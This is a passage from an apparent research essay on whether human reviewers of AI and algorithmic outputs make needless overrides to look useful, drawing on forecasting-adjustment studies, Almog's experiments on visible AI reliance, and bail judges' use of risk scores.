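Levy's judges know how good they are, whereas Scharfstein and Stein's managers and Prat's experts do not. A specialist who has spent years learning where a system goes wrong is more like the judges. A new reviewer who gets no feedback may be more like the managers. The university tutors who could not tell whether their comments had any effect probably had little basis for judging their own skill as reviewers. Reviewers in that position would lean towards approval, unless their own managers made it plain that they expected good reviewers to find errors.

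The risk of being caught also affects which needless changes a reviewer makes. In a benefits office, claimants are likely to complain if they wrongly lose money, but usually not if they receive slightly too much. A caseworker who wants to be seen making changes therefore has a reason to raise awards a little, and these mistakes could stay hidden for a long time. If auditors look mainly for overpayments, a small cut or an edit to the wording would be safer for the caseworker.

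A reviewer can also respond to both pressures at once by keeping the system's decision, which lets them share the blame if it is wrong, and rewriting the letter, which gives them something to put in the log. The models above don't allow for this because their experts choose among a few actions, such as buying or selling, and can't make cosmetic edits. Such edits seem the most natural choice wherever outputs contain text. Where they don't, the models don't settle whether the pressures make reviewers rely on the system more or less, so experiments have to test whether people rely less on AI when others are watching.

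### What needless changes cost

Cosmetic edits mostly waste time, but reversing a correct yes/no decision always makes it wrong. Suppose an AI system decides whether 1,000 claimants are eligible for a benefit and gets 950 right. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors but reverses 10 correct decisions, which brings accuracy to 97 percent. The reviewer has overridden 40 decisions, or 4 percent of the total.

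Now suppose the reviewer believes management wants an override rate of 10 percent. The reviewer needs 60 more changes and picks them at random from the other 960 cases, of which 940 are right and 20 are wrong. On average, 58.75 of these changes spoil a right answer and 1.25 fix an error. Accuracy falls to about 91.3 percent, lower than if nobody had reviewed the cases.

| | Right answers out of 1,000 | Override rate | Override precision |
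|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 950 | 0% | – |
| Reviewer's 40 original overrides | 970 | 4% | 75% |
| The same, plus 60 random changes | 912.5 | 10% | 31% |

About 21 random changes would wipe out the benefit of the review. A sensible reviewer would choose doubtful cases instead of random ones, but even if the 60 extra changes included all 20 remaining errors, the other 40 would spoil right answers, and the total would return to 950. In general, when every case has only two possible answers, overriding more than twice as many cases as the system gets wrong always makes accuracy lower than that of the system alone, because fewer than half of the changes can be corrections.

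### When is an override worth making?

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but wrongly refusing a disabled person's benefit may do far more harm than wrongly granting one. Let *c*₁ be the cost of leaving an error in place, *c*₂ the cost of spoiling a right answer, and *p* the chance, given everything the reviewer knows, that the output is wrong. Approving the output has an expected cost of *p* × *c*₁. Overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*₂, assuming that an override always fixes a wrong output. Overriding is better when *p* × *c*₁ is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*₂, which rearranges to:

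*p* > *c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If leaving an error is as harmful as spoiling a right answer, the reviewer should override only when the output is more likely wrong than right. If leaving an error is nine times as harmful, the reviewer should override when the chance of error is above 10 percent. If spoiling a right answer is four times as harmful, that threshold rises to 80 percent. In the example above, each of the 960 remaining cases had about a 2 percent chance of being wrong, so changing them at random would make sense only if leaving an error were more than 47 times as harmful as spoiling a right answer.

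A reviewer needs to be more certain that an output is wrong when an override might replace one wrong answer with another. For example, a caseworker may correctly sense that an award is wrong but enter a new amount that is also wrong. Suppose overrides correct only half of the wrong outputs they change and leave the rest just as wrong. If changing a right output does as much harm as leaving a wrong one, the reviewer needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the output is wrong before overriding it.

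Wanting to look useful lowers a reviewer's threshold for overriding an output. Suppose the reviewer weighs mistakes properly but also gains a personal benefit, *b*, from each visible change. They will then override whenever *p* is greater than (*c*₂ − *b*) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂). With *c*₁ and *c*₂ both equal to 1 and *b* equal to 0.5, the threshold falls from 50 to 25 percent. Once *b* exceeds *c*₂, the reviewer will override even outputs they know to be right. For most reviewers, the harm from a spoiled decision falls on the claimant. If they give that harm little weight, even a small benefit from looking busy could lead them to override outputs they know to be right.

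Conformity also moves the threshold. A reviewer whose reputation depends only on how often they turn out to be right will override an output only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 50 percent, even if leaving an error does nine times as much harm as changing a right answer. They will therefore approve outputs with a 30 or 40 percent chance of being wrong, which they should override. In a job like that, pressure to make more changes could improve decisions on average, even if reviewers made the extra changes only to look useful.

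## Do forecasters adjust forecasts to show that they are doing their job?

Business forecasting is one of the few fields in which researchers can check large numbers of reviewers' changes against what happened. In many companies, software predicts how much of each product customers will buy in the coming week or month, and a planner then raises the figure, lowers it or leaves it alone. Researchers call the planner's change a judgmental adjustment. The company soon knows its actual sales, so anyone who kept both figures can see which was closer.

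*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) studied four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, an international food company, a subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical company and a maker of own-label cleaning products. Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and observed meetings in which managers discussed and approved adjustments. They also surveyed 149 forecasters, most of them American, who said that a quarter of their forecasts relied on a statistical method alone.

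### How often forecasters make changes

The food company's forecasters adjusted 91 percent of the forecasts their software produced, while the retailer's adjusted about 8 percent. Fildes and Goodwin put the average at 75 percent, which seems to leave out the retailer, because a simple average of all four companies would fall just short of 75 even if the other two had adjusted every forecast. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, gives 19 percent for all the forecasts together, because the retailer supplied most of them, and about 70 percent for the three manufacturers.

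The retailer's low rate may reflect a lack of time more than restraint. Its four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, which left each person about 22 seconds per forecast in a 40-hour week. At a rate of 8 percent, each of them still adjusted around 500 forecasts a week, so they all had plenty of changes to show a manager. The pharmaceutical company had much more time for each product, with 17 review meetings a month that took up about 80 hours of managers' time.

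### Which changes helped

Fildes and Goodwin measured accuracy by the average percentage error, which is the gap between forecast and sales as a percentage of sales, averaged over many forecasts. Outside the retailer, adjustments reduced this error by 3.6 percentage points on average. The working paper's figures for the manufacturers show that this small gain combines a large improvement with a large loss:

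| Manufacturers' adjustments | Number | Average error before | Average error after | Smaller changes in the right direction | Larger changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Forecast lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 63% | 79% |

Raising a forecast increased the error by 10.5 points on average, and lowering one reduced it by 20.3 points. Across all 7,405 adjustments, the average reduction was 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments, the remaining ones would have improved accuracy by more than 20 points. That figure is an average over only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over every forecast they adjusted, the gain would be about 9 points, still more than twice what they achieved.

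A minority of very bad adjustments caused much of the rise in average error on the forecasts that planners raised. The median error on those forecasts fell from 20.2 to 17.6 percent.

The most harmful kind of change moves the forecast in the wrong direction. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the software predicts sales of 600 units, the forecaster raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, so the change increases the error from 20 units to 70. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments and 28 percent of their downward ones were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that removing even half of the wrong-direction upward adjustments would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points.

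Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, offer a simple way to score a single adjustment. They divide the change the forecaster made by the change that would have been perfect:

*β* = (forecaster's figure − software's figure) / (actual sales − software's figure)

A score of 1 means the forecaster removed the whole error. A score between 0 and 2 means the adjustment helped, and a negative score means it went in the wrong direction. The change from 600 to 650 scores −2.5, which Petropoulos and colleagues would class as a "big loss".

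The formula also shows why counting successful adjustments can be misleading. A small change in the right direction nearly always improves a forecast, at least slightly. If the software's forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, a forecaster who made small changes up or down by tossing a coin would therefore improve about half of them. The manufacturers' smaller upward changes went in the right direction 55 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

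The result of a single forecast is weak evidence of whether changing it was sensible, because a pointless change may improve the forecast by luck and a week of bad weather may spoil a well-founded one. Needless changes can be detected only as a pattern across many forecasts.

Most of these changes weren't cosmetic. Half of the manufacturers' upward adjustments raised the forecast by more than about 20 percent. The working paper counts a change as small if it is below the company's median for adjustments in the same direction, so its "smaller" group includes some substantial revisions. Fildes and Goodwin found that the smallest quarter of adjustments, examined separately, did little to improve accuracy. The journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), reports that smaller adjustments often made forecasts worse.

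### The calling card and the long meeting

Fildes and Goodwin write that some changes to forecasts were so slight that forecasters seemed to be leaving a "calling card" to show that they were still doing their job. That would be performative intervention, but Fildes and Goodwin inferred this possible motive from the size of the changes and did not test it.

Fildes and Goodwin also report one consultant's anecdote about forecast review meetings. People tended to change more of the forecasts that came up early. As the meeting went on, they grew tired and felt they had done enough to justify holding it, so they approved the later forecasts with little scrutiny. If this is right, the same managers could make needless changes early in a meeting and rubber-stamp forecasts later. But Fildes and Goodwin give no counts to support the anecdote.

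The story also mixes two explanations. Tired people make fewer changes whether or not they care how the meeting looks, and OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook, describes the same pattern and mentions only tiredness. Like Fildes and Goodwin, it advises companies to discuss their most important products first. Managers who follow this advice might change more of the early forecasts because they know more about those products or care more about getting them right.

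An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A company could shuffle the order of its products and begin some meetings with several forecasts that plainly need changing. Managers who only want to justify the meeting would have done so within minutes by correcting those forecasts, and should make fewer needless changes afterwards. If tiredness is the cause, the number of changes should depend mainly on how long the meeting has lasted.

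### Other reasons for a needless change

People are good at inventing reasons for random movements. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a forecaster who explains a jump in sales by saying that customers stocked up before a price rise. When told that customers didn't stock up before the previous year's price rise, the forecaster replies that interest rates were high then. A statistical forecast comes with no such explanation, so it is easy to overrule.

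Experiments support this explanation. In their working paper, Fildes and colleagues cite research in which people adjusted forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random noise. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. The subjects in such experiments are often students with no job to protect. People can therefore make needless changes without wanting to look useful to an employer, though that wish could still lead to more of them at work.

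Making adjustments may also give forecasters an illusion of control. Skill and effort usually give people more control, as when a musician practises and makes fewer mistakes. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters believe the same applies to sales they can't influence, and that each adjustment strengthens this belief. A forecaster under this illusion would keep making adjustments even if nobody else saw them.

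Optimism best explains why upward changes turned out so much worse than downward ones. Someone who only wanted to leave a mark on a forecast could raise or lower it equally well, so that motive doesn't explain the difference. Fildes and Goodwin think forecasters expect too much from promotions and price cuts, partly because they catch the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

The researchers also checked whether forecasters had only mistimed their adjustments, for example because a promotion took effect late. If so, the next month's adjustment should usually have been in the right direction. But at the manufacturers, 33 percent of the adjustments that followed a wrong-direction one were also in the wrong direction, as were 43 percent of the upward adjustments that followed one.

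Hedging is harder to tell apart from adjusting for show, because it also produces small changes. For example, a forecaster might hear from a salesperson that a big customer may place an extra order, only half believe it, and add 3 percent to be safe. In the data, this looks the same as a change made only to show that the forecaster is doing their job. The smaller changes went in the right direction more often than not, especially when forecasters were lowering a figure, so at least some of them probably reflected real information. Written reasons would help to distinguish the two motives. In the survey, 69 percent of companies claimed to record the reason for every adjustment, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did this effectively.

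Managers' targets are another possible cause. Petropoulos and colleagues list them among the main reasons for adjusting forecasts, along with special events, a wish for ownership and mistaking noise for a pattern. The working paper cites a 1994 study by Fildes in which 92 percent of forecasters at a multinational thought that company politics influenced their forecasts. A planner who raises a forecast to match the sales director's target is trying to please the director, mainly by producing the number the director wants. That planner would have no reason to change a forecast that already matched the target, but someone who wanted to show that they were working would still have to find something to alter.

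### When an inaccurate change is useful

The retailer's forecasters often wanted a figure that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops wouldn't run out of stock. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, they might enter 550, knowing that sales would probably be lower. Judged by accuracy alone, their upward adjustments did badly. They doubled the average error from 32 to 65 percent, and 83 percent of them were too large or in the wrong direction.

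These changes may have been worthwhile, because an empty shelf can cost a shop more than a few unsold boxes. But the retailer had never decided how much risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether the adjustments left it with too much stock, so nobody could say whether they were helping. It also called the adjusted figures "forecasts", which could mislead other managers into treating them as the most likely level of sales.

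*Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) found the same confusion in an experiment with 313 people, more than 85 percent of them experienced forecasters. Participants were more inclined to forecast too high during promotions when the company had a demanding target for keeping products in stock. The paper also cites earlier experiments by Fahimnia and colleagues, in which people let such targets influence their forecasts even when they were clearly told to predict the most likely level of sales and were rewarded for accuracy.

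A change can also make a forecast less accurate and still make money. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a field experiment in which a chain of spare-parts shops let merchants override the forecasts that its inventory algorithm used. Profits were 4.92 percent higher on average than with automation alone. The study's data also support earlier warnings that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily increase profits. The higher profits are good evidence that the power to override can be valuable, but they don't show that every override was useful, since a few very profitable ones could outweigh many that achieved nothing.

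The same difficulty would arise in a benefits office. An auditor who judged a caseworker's edits only by whether the award was correct would see a rewritten letter as needless, even if it saved a confused claimant from having to call the office. Auditors need to know what a reviewer was trying to improve before they call a change needless.

### What forecasters say about their motives

Unlike Fildes and Goodwin, who guessed at motives, Dilek Önkal and Sinan Gönül asked people about them. In *Judgmental Adjustment* (2005), they report that people who produce forecasts and people who use them both seem to see adjustment as "a sign of caring about the forecast". If colleagues share this view, someone who leaves a forecast alone may look as if they don't care, like the caseworker with an empty log.

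Gönül's later review, *A Popular and Important Tool for Forecast Users* (2013), lists the motives that came up in those interviews. Some were about accuracy, such as adding inside information or allowing for unusual events. But forecast users also wanted to feel responsible and in control, and they saw adjusting a forecast as a way to complete it and make it their own.

Gönül also surveyed 124 professionals in Turkey who used financial forecasts from outside sources. The fullest account is Gönül's doctoral thesis, *User Perspective in Judgmental Adjustments* (2007). About 77 percent of participants adjusted forecasts at least occasionally. They rated the importance of reasons for adjusting on a seven-point scale, with an average of 5.33 for gaining control of a forecast and taking responsibility for it, and 5.15 for adding their own knowledge and experience. The published version, Gönül,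 Önkal and Goodwin, *Expectations, use and judgmental adjustment of external financial and economic forecasts*, also includes a need to take responsibility among the reasons for adjusting.

These answers show that people have reasons besides accuracy for adjusting forecasts, but wanting to own a forecast is different from wanting others to see you at work. None of the nine reasons that Gönül asked participants to rate mentioned looking useful to colleagues or managers. Participants could have raised this motive in an open question, but few people would volunteer it.

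Nearly 64 percent of participants were owners, partners, chief executives or board members. Even if all the other participants adjusted forecasts, at least 40 percent of the whole sample must have been senior people who also did so. These people had less reason than a junior planner to prove to a boss that they were doing their job. However, Gönül recruited participants through personal contacts and referrals, so the results may not represent forecast users in general.

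About 87 percent of participants thought that adjusting made forecasts more accurate at least occasionally, and 85.5 percent thought that it made them more persuasive. But 64.5 percent had no system of feedback on forecasts, not even an informal one of their own. Because they never compared the results, many of them could sincerely believe in adjustments that did no good.

Feedback was more common among people who often adjusted forecasts (49 percent) than among those who rarely did (24 percent). This doesn't fit well with the idea that frequent adjusters mainly want to look busy, because people with that motive would have little reason to find out how often they were wrong. The evidence is weak, though, because the survey didn't measure whether the adjustments improved anything.

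About 31 percent of participants said another person checked their adjusted forecasts, and four-fifths of this group said the checker made further changes at least sometimes. Just over half said the checker frequently asked them to explain their adjustments. So a forecast could pass from an outside supplier to a manager and then to the manager's colleague, and change at each step. Participants generally thought the extra changes helped, but the survey had no sales or market figures to test this against.

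### Newer data and AI forecasts

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and partly confirmed the pattern in the four companies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of products, although results varied between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, and large downward ones were more likely to improve it.

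They also found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. Forecasters seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), a talk about the same data, gives a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism as examples of what can prompt a change. A forecaster who overreacts to last month's error is making an honest mistake. This explains many needless changes without assuming that forecasters are concerned about appearances.

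Much of this research concerns fairly simple statistical methods, and some forecasters may have been right to distrust them. At the four companies, repeating the last period's sales sometimes gave a better forecast than the software did. Newer studies examine how planners use machine-learning systems.

In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) examined how planners at a large European retailer responded to about 30 million AI forecasts. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, planners changed about 5 percent of the forecasts. Only half of the changes improved the forecast, and accuracy did not improve on average. Planners often made large upward adjustments, many of which were inaccurate.

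With an override precision of 50 percent, the planners achieved little for the time they spent, but we can't infer from that figure why they intervened. They left about 95 percent of the forecasts alone, so they clearly felt no need to adjust every one. The large upward changes also look more like optimism, or fear of running out of stock, than attempts to be seen doing something, since a planner who wanted only that could choose a smaller and safer change.

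Planners can still improve a machine-learning forecast. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found in a retail field experiment that human intervention helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and was least likely to help with short-term forecasts in uncertain conditions. This is awkward for a company that wants people to step in whenever things look unpredictable, because people tend to see patterns in random swings.

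A company's switch to AI may itself lead staff to make larger adjustments to forecasts. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combines two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. In the journal article's abstract, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report that the retailer's staff made significantly larger adjustments to the AI system's forecasts. The experiments showed no such effect from the type of system alone. In both settings, people reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI.

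The researchers think that people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. This explanation is close to algorithm aversion, and it could apply even if nobody were watching the planners. Planners who feel threatened by the new system might also want to show that it still needs supervision, but the study has no direct evidence of this. The retailer's staff may have reacted to other things that changed along with the software, which could explain why the laboratory results were different.

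People made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved. This counts against a strong version of the calling-card idea, in which planners keep making the same changes however good the software becomes. A weaker version could still be true, because planners might make just as many changes to better forecasts but keep each one small. To rule that out, researchers would need to count the tiny adjustments as well as measure the average size.

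None of these studies varied whether a manager could see who had changed a forecast. The closest is probably Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, which used experiments to study how supervisors choose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision of it. The same set-up could test whether planners make fewer changes when their revisions are anonymous.

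### Needless changes without a legal mandate

No law required any of these companies to have people review their sales forecasts. Some had routines that resemble an in-house mandate, such as the pharmaceutical company's monthly meetings, but the researchers did not compare these companies with similar ones that used the software's forecasts unchanged. The evidence therefore shows that people make many needless changes even without a legal duty to review, but not whether such a duty would lead them to make more.

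Suppose a new law requires caseworkers in a benefits office to review every draft, and half of their overrides are needless. That figure alone would not show that the law caused the needless overrides, because the planners in the study by Khosrowabadi and colleagues did no better, and no law required them to review forecasts.

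## Do people rely less on AI when others can see it?

Unlike the forecasting studies, a field experiment on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, varied whether an evaluator could see how much people relied on AI. In the experiment, reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), 450 American freelancers took a half-hour job in July 2025 sorting 50 blurred photographs into categories such as "bear" and "oven".

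For each photograph, the worker first chose one of 16 categories and then saw an AI system's answer. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep their own or switch to the AI's, but could not pick a third. Almog correctly told everyone that the AI was right 85 percent of the time. No worker was as accurate alone, and their first answers were right about 55 percent of the time on average.

The job paid $10, and workers could be invited back to do it again for $20. A human resources (HR) specialist would score them to help decide who returned. Almog told a random third of the workers that the specialist would see only the percentage of their final answers that were right. The others were told that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. Almog told all of them that the specialist had been instructed to judge who would be most accurate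 if they did the same AI-assisted task again. Anyone who believed this should have switched to the AI's answer whenever it was more likely to be right.

Workers switched on 30.5 percent of images when the specialist couldn't see it, and on 26.2 percent when the specialist could. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. For a typical worker, that means about two fewer switches and one or two more wrong answers in 50 images. Both effects are modest but statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

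An override means keeping an answer against the AI's advice. Almog's figures imply that workers did this on about 17 percent of images when switching was hidden and about 21 percent when it was visible. When switching was hidden, the workers' final accuracy was 5.9 points below the AI's, so harmful overrides must have outnumbered helpful ones by about six per 100 images. At most a third of the 17 overrides can therefore have improved the result. When switching was visible, at most 29 percent can have done so.

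Almog found no sign that visibility made workers more careful about when to trust the AI. Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Almog also randomly reversed 14 percent of the switches in the records of workers whose switching was hidden. This reduced the average gain from using the AI from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points that workers gained when their switching was visible. Workers who knew that the specialist would see their switching therefore did about as well as if they had rejected extra recommendations at random.

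### What the workers were afraid of

After the task, Almog told the workers that they would receive public feedback on their Upwork profiles, and let each of them choose whether it would compliment their hard work, their skill at the task or their confidence in their own judgment. Workers whose switching had been visible also learned that the feedback would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Of these workers, 25.8 percent chose confidence, compared with 11.9 percent of those whose switching had been hidden. Hard work was the most popular choice in both groups.

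This suggests that workers thought heavy use of AI would make them look unsure of themselves. Almog had reminded the second group that heavy use might worry future employers, so the instructions may have caused some of the concern. But the instructions didn't suggest which compliment would help, and a later questionnaire also supported this interpretation. More than 280 of the workers rated how important it was to show employers each of the three qualities. They rated confidence in their own judgment as the least important for work in general but the most important for work with AI.

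Every switch in this task was also a change of mind, so some workers might have worried about looking unsure rather than dependent on a machine. They might have been just as reluctant to let the specialist see them defer to a human colleague. Repeating the experiment with human advice would show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

Almog also tried to reassure about half of the workers whose switching was visible by telling them that the specialist already knew about their careful screening and good record on Upwork. These workers switched 4.6 percentage points less often than the hidden group, compared with 4.0 points for those who got no reassurance, so the reassurance did not weaken the effect as Almog had expected. Many of the reassured workers explained that it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. A manager who tells caseworkers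 "I know you're good at this" may not make them any more comfortable with approving correct drafts.

The workers had some reason to expect a penalty for switching to the AI's answer, because they imposed one themselves. Almog later asked 93 of them to score 20 other workers, based on each one's accuracy and how often they had switched. A higher score made Almog more likely to pair the evaluator with that worker, and evaluators would earn more if their worker did well in the next round. On average, each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36, so three more switches lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

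Prejudice may not fully explain the penalty. Someone who reaches 80 percent accuracy with few switches probably got more images right alone, and an evaluator might expect that person to do better next time. All the evaluators had also worked under the rule that made switching visible, which could have suggested to them that switching mattered.

Almog's model of the workers' choice resembles the earlier calculation of when an override is worth making. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in their own answer, *κ* the chance that the AI is right, and *λ* the penalty the worker expects for each visible switch, measured in correct answers. The worker should switch when:

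*p* < *κ* − *λ*

If nobody can see the switch, *λ* is zero and the worker switches whenever the AI is more likely to be right than they are. The evaluators applied a penalty of *λ* = 0.36. With *κ* at 0.85, that penalty lowers the threshold for switching from 0.85 to 0.49. A worker who is 60 percent sure of their own answer would keep it, even though the AI's answer has an 85 percent chance of being right.

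But even with evaluators like these, the workers' actual response would have lowered their scores overall. Switching 4.3 percentage points less often would have added about 1.5 points, while losing 2.7 percentage points of accuracy would have subtracted 2.7. To benefit, they would have had to reject the AI's advice mainly when they were fairly sure of their own answers.

### The same effect without a career at stake

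Workers on Upwork depend on their reputations, so they could have been protecting their future income. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) removed that motive. In the experiment, 220 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, did the same task for a fixed payment and a possible $5 bonus. The bonus depended only on whether their final answer to one randomly chosen image was right. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to hear whether they had won it. Half knew the caller would also tell them how their use of AI compared with other people's.

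A minute or two with a stranger had about the same effect as the chance of being rehired:

| Percentage of images | Upwork, switching hidden | Upwork, switching visible | Video call without AI review | Video call with AI review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 55.3 | 56.1 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5 | 26.2 | 44.0 | 39.5 |
| Overrode the AI (calculated from the other results) | about 17 | about 21 | about 12 | about 16 |
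| Final answer right | 79.1 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 78.2 |

The participants lowered their chances of a bonus to avoid slight awkwardness. Almog estimates that the answers they kept instead of switching were right only about 25 percent of the time. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review of their AI use said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 who didn't expect one. Those who expected a review were also less likely to agree strongly that they had used the AI well.

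In Dasgupta and Prat's model of fund managers, pointless trading stops once managers have no job to protect. Almog's participants had no job to protect and still rejected good advice. This suggests that job security wouldn't completely remove the pressure on a reviewer. Almog recruited only people willing to join a video call, so the effect could be stronger among those who avoid such calls.

Almog also found that the video call affected non-white participants but not white ones. This was an exploratory comparison in a small sample, and the larger Upwork experiment found no such difference, so the difference may well be due to chance.

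### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Other experiments confirm that people who use AI can lose standing. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, read about a doctor choosing a new medicine for a patient with diabetes and rated the doctor's clinical skill on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.93 when the description didn't mention AI, 3.79 when the doctor relied mainly on generative AI and 4.99 when the doctor used it only to check a decision. On balance, the clinicians thought generative AI was useful for making accurate assessments.

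The doctor who made a decision and then checked it with AI lost less respect than the one who started with AI. Under a human-in-the-loop mandate, the system usually produces an answer first and the person then checks it. Yang and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, but it seems closer to the one the clinicians judged most harshly. A doctor in that position might want colleagues to see a few disagreements with the AI. However, the study measured opinions of an imaginary doctor, not how real doctors respond to such opinions. Its participants were also volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, so they may not be typical.

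Office workers expect similar judgments. In four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found that people who use AI at work expect and receive lower ratings of their competence and motivation. An earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), gives more detail on three of the experiments. Participants expected to look lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than from another source. Others did judge AI users that way, even compared with people who had received different help. This suggests that help from AI carries a stigma of its own, which partly answers the question Almog's design leaves open.

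In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers the same computer code but gave them different accounts of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average.

These attitudes may soften as AI becomes a normal part of work. In a hiring task described on the poster, people who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, frequent AI users judged others less harshly in the fourth experiment, and the penalty disappeared when the task was clearly suited to AI. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins gave their ratings in August and September 2024 and might be more forgiving now.

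### Judges who override an algorithm

Experiments with blurred photographs show how an audience can affect people's use of AI, but the participants had little experience of the task and nobody else depended on their answers. Bail judges also choose whether to follow an algorithm, with much more at stake. In a large American city, an algorithm scores each arrested person's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention, but the judge makes the final decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 of these cases, which 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

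The judges overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain and 12 percent of recommendations to release, or 18 percent overall. To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers had to estimate what detained people would have done if released. They could do this because cases reach judges more or less at random. If a very lenient judge releases nearly everyone with low risk scores, that judge's cases show how such defendants behave on release. The researchers extrapolated from the more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Their method therefore measures only whether each judge released the right people, and doesn't count general leniency or strictness as a mistake.

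On average, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that nearly 70 percent made overrides no better than random ones. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm apparently did so because they made good use of information it lacked.

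The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar kinds of defendants, so a court manager couldn't have told them apart by override rate.

This is strong evidence of overrides that made outcomes worse, but the judges may have had many reasons for them. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, though it could also reflect a fear of being blamed for the next one. Either explanation could hold even if the judges had no wish to look useful.

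### When scrutiny leads to more agreement

An audience does not always make people reject algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. The data cover 55 judges, of whom 17 faced re-election in 2017 (online appendix).

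The two audiences probably cared about different things. Almog's workers feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment, while an elected judge has more to fear from a released defendant who commits a crime. Voters may not know what the algorithm recommended. The judges might simply have wanted to look tough, which in high-risk cases means agreeing with the algorithm.

A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. This result is consistent with the idea that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If the defendant commits a crime after a lenient decision, a judge who followed the algorithm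 has an excuse, much like the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model who make the same mistake as everyone else.

The election study shows why motives are so hard to identify from ordinary records. Almog points out that public scrutiny and judges' incentives change together, because voters pay most attention to judges who may soon lose their jobs. Comparing workplaces would raise similar problems. An office might show managers each caseworker's agreement rate because its AI has made serious mistakes, in which case more overrides would be sensible. Almog avoided these problems by randomly choosing whose switching the specialist would see, while keeping the task, the AI and the pay the same.

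### How far this applies to mandated review

Almog's experiments are good evidence that people override accurate AI more often when others can see how much they rely on it, and that the extra overrides worsen results. They also give some evidence about motive, since only the visibility of switching changed. But the workers wanted to look confident and be rehired, which isn't quite the same as wanting to prove that a human reviewer is necessary.

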